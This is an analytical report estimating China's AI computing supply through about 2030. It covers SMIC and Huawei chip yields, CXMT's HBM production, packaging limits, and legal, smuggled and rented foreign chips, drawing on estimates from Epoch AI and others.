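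New factories could raise W. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates a network of chip factories, and cite reporting that their combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two dedicated Huawei plants whose ownership is unclear. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Huawei was involved in Hua Hong's effort.

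In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7nm-class logic. An estimate for 2026 should therefore treat the new factories mainly as a possible addition, but a forecast for 2028 that leaves them out could be far too low.

### The stock of dies from TSMC

Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of SMIC's output, because many of the dies came from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the sources behind the CSIS report gave a lower number, enough for about a million 910Cs, or two million dies.

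These estimates have changed a lot. In 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers this way, which it called a fairly low volume compared with SMIC's production of the earlier Ascend 910B. But 2.9 million dies would require at least 36,000 wafers, even if every die worked.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those accelerators contain about 2 million dies in all. SMIC made Ascend dies in this period, and Patel and colleagues expected it to make more in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. But the stock of TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years' shipments, with some left over for packaging losses, so the shipment figures do not confirm any particular SMIC yield.

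Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use it up that year. A forecaster can add whatever remains to D once, but should not treat it as a supply that renews each year.

### Transistor density

A die's performance depends partly on how many transistors fit on it, because more transistors allow more arithmetic units within the size limit of about 850 mm². Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and give it a name such as 7nm. These names no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes.

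Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor and measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3. TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7nm process, has 107.7 million. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators, has about 224 million, so a Rubin die can hold about twice as many transistors as an N+3 die of the same size.

The two dies of an Ascend 950 could hold about 90 billion transistors at N+3's full density, while two maximum-size dies on N3P could hold about 380 billion. Real designs are less dense, but the calculation shows how two disadvantages compound. SMIC's process fits half as many transistors per unit of area as N3P, and its yields push Huawei towards dies less than half the maximum size.

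A chip made on an older process also uses more power for the same work, which matters for accelerators that already draw hundreds of watts. In the phone processors that Ahmad and Wagner compared, an Apple efficiency core was 20 percent faster at integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Huawei core. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design rather than the manufacturing process.

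SMIC reaches its present density by printing the finest layers in several passes. The smallest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, which is too close for the double patterning that is enough on N6. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning instead, which takes more steps and tolerates less alignment error. Each extra step raises costs and can introduce defects, so putting more transistors on each die can also reduce the number of working dies per wafer.

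Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's successor, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5nm process. They consider each necessary change plausible but expect combining them to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. TSMC is also increasing its density, and Epoch AI expects it to keep roughly a twofold lead through 2030.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors in the same footprint without printing smaller features, but the chip works only if both layers do. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with between 1 and 2 percent of stacks of two 800 mm² dies, even if bonding never failed. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid some of that waste. Huawei plans to use the technique in phones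 first and in an Ascend accelerator in 2030.

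## Memory and packaging as limits on finished chips

A processor die is no use for AI without memory beside it. Processors have improved faster than the memory that supplies them with data, a problem Zakaria calls the memory wall in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. Chipmakers developed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease this problem. HBM can only be added while the chip is being packaged, so a chip designer that runs out of it cannot turn its remaining dies into finished chips.

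Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's accelerator shipments in 2025. They forecast that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 accelerators, including those with TSMC dies.

In the formula for training capacity, this limit is M/m, where m is the number of memory stacks per accelerator. A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, and a 910B uses four. The newer 950DT also uses four, but they are larger and faster.

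### The foreign stockpile

The United States announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers. In those four weeks, it shipped about 7 million stacks to China, which Epoch AI values at roughly $1.4 billion. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks from Samsung in total, and 13 million from all suppliers combined.

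At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks would make 1.6 million 910Cs if every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that only 80 percent do, which lowers the maximum to 1.3 million. Huawei had also used up much of the stockpile by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the company received 80 percent of it and made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. In millions of stacks, that left

$$13\times 0.8-\frac{0.30\times 4+0.61\times 8}{0.8}=2.8$$

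which is enough for 350,000 910Cs before packaging losses and 280,000 after them. The result is sensitive because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If Huawei had received 90 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it would have had enough left for about 410,000.

Smuggling adds to the supply. Patel and colleagues accused two distributors of Samsung's HBM of sending it to China inside nonworking chips so the buyer could recover the memory. Epoch AI treats the distributors' unusually high revenue as payment for smuggled HBM and converts that revenue to an amount of memory at $15 a gigabyte. It estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, bringing the total to 430,000.

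Epoch AI calls this estimate speculative, and the price is a weak point. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites sources who say that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would account for only 50,000 910Cs. But the markup may have gone to middlemen further along the supply chain, in which case the lower price is correct.

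### How CXMT makes HBM, and how much of it works

China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, which had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and an HBM stack usually consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies. To make a stack, a factory etches vertical holes through each die, fills them with copper, grinds the silicon thin, and then stacks and bonds the dies so that the copper connections line up.

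CXMT has enough DRAM. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, and estimated that less than half of China's wafers would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its production lines to HBM. Some of the restricted bonding machines have older, slower substitutes, and CXMT can still buy leading tools from Japan for making the vertical connections.

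CXMT also loses most of its HBM3 during stacking. According to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which relays a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun, only 25 to 30 percent of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks work when they come off the line. About 70 percent of those pass the final test, which leaves 18 to 21 percent of the total. Making the roughly 3,000 vertical connections in each stack is among the most troublesome steps, and one defect can ruin all eight layers. Hindustan Times also puts the usable share at a fifth.

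Reuters reported in October 2026 that CXMT's yield for the next generation, HBM3E, was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. It isn't clear whether those figures were measured before or after a final test. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months anyway, because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this stage as trial production, with mass production possible in 2027.

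Small differences in yield at each layer become large ones over a whole stack. If every layer is equally likely to fail, a 20 percent yield for an eight-layer stack means that each layer succeeds about 82 percent of the time, and a 70 percent yield means about 96 percent. With twelve layers, those stack yields would fall to 9 percent and 59 percent. This simplified calculation helps explain why Epoch AI expects the 950DTs made in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the 144 that Huawei also advertises. Four eight-layer stacks of HBM3E-class memory hold 96 gigabytes, and four twelve-layer stacks hold 144. Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both versions.

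### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei starts with SemiAnalysis's forecasts of the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much.

Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM is equivalent to about 90,000 CXMT wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that a full year at 30,000 a month would give. CXMT reaches that monthly rate only in December, and the five-month delay between wafer and finished accelerator applies here too. The accelerators finished in 2026 therefore depend on wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026.

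Epoch AI then applies a yield and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. That would give Huawei enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. These chips would contain 960,000 stacks, so on these assumptions a CXMT wafer supplies roughly 12 to 16 working stacks, depending on how many are lost in packaging.

Domestic HBM is only one of four sources of memory in the estimate. The table lists H100-equivalents for each source, calculated with the conversion rates given earlier.

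| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpile, extended by HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's units add up to 1.5 million, with a combined computing power of about 890,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median of 880,000. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million accelerators come to 23 million H100e. Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators, each with nearly seven times as much computing power, so its total is about 26 times Huawei's. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's total is 6 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

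Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported a figure of 1.5 million, as Huawei's own expectation for the year. This agreement is only limited support for Epoch AI's total, because half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, also came from a report of Huawei's plans.

Forecasts of CXMT's production differ widely. According to Digital Today, foreign media have reported a plan for 60,000 HBM3 wafers a month in 2026, twice the rate that Epoch AI uses, while the trade publication DigiTimes considered mass production in 2026 unlikely. The disagreement matters less for 2026 than for later years. If CXMT reached 60,000 by December, Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM would rise by only about two-thirds because of the five-month delay. If CXMT and XMC produced no HBM at all, Huawei would lose 240,000 accelerators, about 14 percent of its computing power for the year. Once the stockpile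 is gone, an error of the same size would affect nearly everything Huawei makes with HBM.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They assumed eight stacks per accelerator, while Epoch AI's similar estimate of 240,000 assumes four. At four each, 2 million stacks would make 500,000 950DTs, or about 300,000 if Huawei gets 75 percent of the stacks and 20 percent are lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei couldn't make a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it includes the 950PR, which doesn't need foreign HBM.

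An estimate for China as a whole has to include the HBM that goes to chip designers other than Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's HBM3E. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall to 65 percent by 2028. If the other companies got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, China's output from domestic HBM would be about 30 percent higher than Huawei's in 2026 and nearly 50 percent higher in 2028.

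### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by designing the 950PR to use a different type of memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT was already making in large quantities. The 950PR was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT could not have supplied HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A purported photograph also shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT may have made a custom design for Huawei instead of standard LPDDR.

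The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's accelerators for 2026 and about 43 percent of their computing power, so the estimate depends heavily on how useful the chip is for training. The first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, can tolerate slower memory. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which has the model write many answers and rewards the better ones. Writing answers is decode work, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues consider ordinary memory unsuitable for training leading models this way and for serving models on a large scale.

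The 950PRs add some usable capacity, because a laboratory could use them for the first stage of training or for processing prompts and keep its HBM accelerators for generating text. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same memory bandwidth and 4-bit speed, and Epoch AI suspects that American laboratories may use it to process prompts. But the total of 880,000 H100e, which falls to about 500,000 without the 950PRs, implies more flexibility than Huawei's customers will have.

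Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further accelerators of this kind. The company could change these plans if HBM remains scarce. Developers may also find methods that need less memory bandwidth, but those methods would help Nvidia's customers too.

### The gap with Nvidia through 2030

Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia with a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. It separates the effect of scarce memory from that of weaker chips. If C is the computing power each company produces in a year and G is the HBM in its finished accelerators, the gap is the product of two ratios:

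$$\frac{C_{\text{Nvidia}}}{C_{\text{Huawei}}}=\frac{G_{\text{Nvidia}}}{G_{\text{Huawei}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{Nvidia}}/G_{\text{Nvidia}}}{C_{\text{Huawei}}/G_{\text{Huawei}}}$$

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

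The first ratio shrinks as CXMT adds wafers and raises its yield. The second grows as Nvidia moves from its 2026 models to Rubin Ultra, which has far more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows to nearly 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's output approaches 100 million.

The 2028 figures depend heavily on a design that Nvidia may not have settled. Early reports said Rubin Ultra would have a terabyte of memory, but more recent ones describe versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, because HBM is scarce and expensive for Nvidia too. Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia returned to a terabyte, its advantage per gigabyte would fall from nine times to a little over two times, and the combined gap would fall to about 25 times. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty range, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times.

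Huawei, too, can partly choose how much computing power it gets per gigabyte of memory. It could put less HBM beside each processor and get more computing power from the same HBM supply. Each accelerator would then hold a smaller model, or each model would need more chips, and SMIC would have to make more dies.

Epoch AI also tests what would happen if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028. This would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. Huawei's output would rise elevenfold to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

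Even that may be too generous, because it assumes Huawei would have enough dies. The Ascend 960, which Huawei would be making in 2028, is worth about one H100e, so the scenario requires about 11 million of them. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950 on the same SMIC process, which probably means it needs about twice as much silicon. A wafer yields 25 of the 950, so it would yield about half as many of the 960, and 11 million would take about 73,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. HBM would no longer be the clear limit, and Huawei would have to outbid phone makers and rival chip designers for SMIC's wafers.

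Expanding Chinese production is a more realistic way to get that much memory. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers from the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. The estimate relies on guesses about an accelerator whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

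Two million wafers is well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, but forecasts of Chinese memory production have risen before. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. The later SemiAnalysis forecasts in Epoch AI's model imply about 500,000 a month in 2028.

### What advanced packaging does

TSMC's main packaging method is chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. Nvidia's H200 uses a version whose interposer is a single piece of silicon, while Blackwell uses an organic layer with small silicon bridges where the wiring must be densest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows about eight weeks from packaging to shipment.

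A package fails if any essential part or connection fails. If each of n parts goes on successfully with probability q, and failures are independent, the packaging yield is

$$Y_{\text{pack}}=q^n$$

A 910C has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten parts has a 98 percent success rate, 82 percent of packages work, but at 95 percent only 60 percent do. Epoch AI's assumed package yield of 80 percent implies a success rate of 97.8 percent per part. At that rate, about 87 percent of 950DT packages would work because each has only four HBM stacks, assuming other parts cause no losses.

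Packaging failures usually waste good components. At an 80 percent packaging yield, a manufacturer uses an average of ten good HBM stacks for each finished 910C, which contains eight. These losses compound those from making the HBM. A 96-gigabyte 950DT contains 32 DRAM dies. If 80 percent of packages and 20 percent of CXMT's HBM stacks work, the supply chain uses about 200 DRAM dies for each finished 950DT. With SK Hynix's 70 percent stack yield, it would use about 57.

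TSMC has expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly. Epoch AI collects estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, it uses 90,000 to 110,000, while TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* gives 120,000 to 140,000.

Wafer counts overstate the growth in finished accelerators, because packages are getting larger. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase its largest package from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 15 of the smaller packages but fewer than six of the larger ones. Each larger package holds more computing power, so a fair comparison would count H100-equivalents per packaging wafer.

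Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover relatively few of the tools they need. Epoch AI therefore assumes that HBM limits Huawei's output through 2028, and treats its figures as upper bounds because packaging or dies could run out first. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack HBM for CXMT, so they may have to expand chip packaging and HBM stacking at the same time.

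### Finding the binding constraint

Chip companies don't publish how many accelerators their supply of each input could support, so analysts have to look for signs of shortage. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) did this for Nvidia to assess whether making H200s for China would leave American customers with fewer chips. It examined whether the H200 shares inputs with newer accelerators, whether those inputs were scarce, and whether they would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

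IFP found all three main inputs in short supply. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its 3nm wafers was three times its capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC's packaging lines were overbooked until at least the middle of the year, and Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers, more than half of the expected total. A shortage of any one of these inputs would be enough to force H200s to compete with other accelerators.

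The reported shortages are a poor guide to which input most limits AI chip production. The largest was in 3nm wafers, with a third of demand met, but that demand includes phone makers' orders, and customers who expect rationing may order more than they need. TSMC also makes Blackwell on an older process, so a 3nm shortage affects Rubin more directly.

Epoch AI instead compares how much of each input the AI industry uses. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. An accelerator designer could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but getting more HBM or packaging required new production lines. A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because HBM and CoWoS have few other uses and AI companies would buy most of them even in a glut.

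The order in which the shortages appeared is better evidence. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. Their share fell to between 80 and 85 percent as TSMC expanded, but in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's HBM. Memory makers couldn't keep up, and major customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. TechSoda describes the same change in 2026, when the packaging shortage eased but customers waited just as long for accelerators because HBM was scarce.

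Logic chip production may be the next limit. IFP cites estimates that AI chips will take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, which would leave little capacity for AI chip companies to gain by outbidding phone makers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding constraint on AI companies, even though the five largest American spenders plan almost $700 billion of capital investment in 2026.

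The limiting input also determines how much making one accelerator reduces production of another. An H200 uses six HBM stacks, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight of the same kind. If HBM is the limit, IFP calculates that every 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s, and that the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. IFP presents this as a maximum because it assumes that HBM makers can't increase production. If processor dies were the limit instead, each H200, which has one die, would displace half of a B200, which has two, and the U.S. loss would be about 1.1 times China's gain.

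A single input can also have its own bottlenecks. IFP notes that SK Hynix's HBM output depends at least as much on specialised bonding machines as on DRAM wafers, and nearly all of those machines come from one supplier. If the machines were already running full time, more wafers would not produce more HBM.

More processor dies would not increase the number of accelerators Huawei can build with domestic HBM in 2026. Doubling CXMT's yield could double that number to about 480,000, if packaging lines could handle them. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, China's advanced factories could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with about 300,000 on domestic HBM. At the seven 910Cs per wafer calculated earlier, 5 million would take about 60,000 wafers a month, which is all the advanced capacity they expected SMIC to have and would leave none for Huawei's phones.

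## Imported, smuggled and rented computing power

Chinese chip companies supply only about a third of the computing power that China can use, according to a count ChinaTalk published in April 2026. The rest comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rented abroad.

| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
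| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese companies' total. Nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, had sold about 1.2 million chips, but these add only about 200,000 H100e because they are much weaker.

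The range for the total is probably too wide. It runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, and nearly all of that uncertainty would come from smuggling, rentals and the rating of Huawei's chips.

### Legal imports

Company accounts are the best evidence on legal imports. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report and divides it among their chip models. This method works well for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips in ChinaTalk's count. The method works less well for the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the 2022 controls. ChinaTalk had to estimate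 China's share of those sales, and that estimate accounts for most of the uncertainty in its legal total.

Few large legal shipments to China have followed those of the H20. Since January 2026 the United States has considered applications to sell China the H200 and comparable chips case by case. Exporters must show that American buyers won't lose out and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, and their Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The H200 also carries a 25 percent tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

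80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off. In July, American officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped since the approval "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that China granted exceptions to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. American licences reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 H200s. If all three companies bought that many, they would add 225,000 H100e, about as much computing power as all of China's H20s.

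A count limited to data-centre accelerators also misses graphics cards, a newer source of AI computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026. People normally use these cards for games and design, and they fall just below the limits in the export rules. The computing power they add depends heavily on which models the companies bought.

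### Customs records

Customs records can show hardware crossing borders when company accounts don't show where it ended up. Epoch AI's chip-imports explorer uses them to calculate its national shares. But if a server leaves a country without a correct export record, it is still counted there.

Comparing the importer's and exporter's records of the same trade can reveal some of these missing exports. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The largest smuggling case in its database works out at about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in those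 years.

That conversion assumes that the whole gap consists of AI servers, but customs categories are too broad to confirm this. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes a jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia to $1.9 billion in a single month, but the category was "computer systems", and the records could not show whether the machines were for Malaysian data centres or for buyers further along the supply chain. Two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as one recording goods by where they were made and the other by the last port they passed through.

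China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export of high-performance American AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. This makes the smuggling explanation more likely, because ordinary servers would not have needed the permits. Smuggling as a whole may have fallen by less, since some of it may have moved to other countries.

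### Court cases and resale markets

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only finished chips and servers, so smuggled memory that Huawei puts into its Ascend chips counts toward domestic production.

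The number of smuggled chips is estimated in two ways, from chips diverted out of the legitimate supply chain and from chips resold to buyers in China. The two numbers should roughly match because each smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, the US Justice Department alleges that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for.

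Some of these chips may never have reached China. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers did, and other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion did, so Epoch AI's estimate ranges from half to all of it. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty to exporting or attempting to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. That would be about 6,400 chips at the $25,000 per chip implied by another case in the database, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China.

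Epoch AI then corrects for cases that nobody has discovered. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60). It bases this partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

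The model's median estimate for diverted chips is about 530,000 H100e. A quarter of that is roughly 130,000, less than half of what the court cases allege. In effect, the model discounts the allegations by more than half and then multiplies the remainder by four, which implies a detection rate of 25 percent. With the same discount, a detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give about 165,000. The court cases provide a rough lower bound for the estimate but little evidence about the multiplier.

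To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, a method from an earlier CNAS study. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year in total, but a few very large vendors could raise the total substantially. Epoch AI also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled computing power passes through such vendors, and scales up to include the rest. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

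Epoch AI combined its diversion and resale estimates by running many simulations and averaging a result from each, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one estimate is often paired with a low result from the other. This narrowing would be justified if the estimates were independent measurements, but several cases appear in both, and the billion dollars of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may overlap with the Supermicro case. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two results in each simulation, the range would have stayed at roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

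Agreement with other estimates doesn't add much confidence, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on work by CNAS, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. Their cumulative chip counts are fairly close, at 378,000 and 466,000. The gap in H100e is wider, at 452,000 against 663,000, mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. A single case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro indictment became public.

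In November 2026, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The chips were reportedly H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas Epoch AI's 50,000 missing processors were mostly Blackwells, so the two accounts may not describe the same hardware. Replacing the earlier allegation with this one would raise the total in Epoch AI's database from 282,000 to about 410,000 H100e, if all of the chips had arrived by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk says $7.5 billion was the value of all the Nvidia chips Megaspeed reportedly bought, and some of those stayed in its data centres.

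Physical finds are much smaller. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a customer in Malaysia. The rack is equivalent to about 180 H100e. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June and 30 more in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips each, those servers would have held about 800 chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that searches public records, found 56 chips in one six-month set of records. It counted only chips that the documents named, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. These finds prove that restricted hardware reaches China, but they can't be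 used to estimate how much.

### Why rented capacity is so uncertain

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad never cross China's border, and cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Analysts therefore depend on contracts and data-centre records that happen to become public.

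Some rental contracts are reported in detail, but the tenant often has to be inferred. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk counts each B200 as 2.5 H100e, so the deal covers about 37,500 H100e. By contrast, DayOne, which runs two large data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from what it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance.

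In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of US computing power, the widest published range. The lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists and company documents have revealed. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces it to 9 million.

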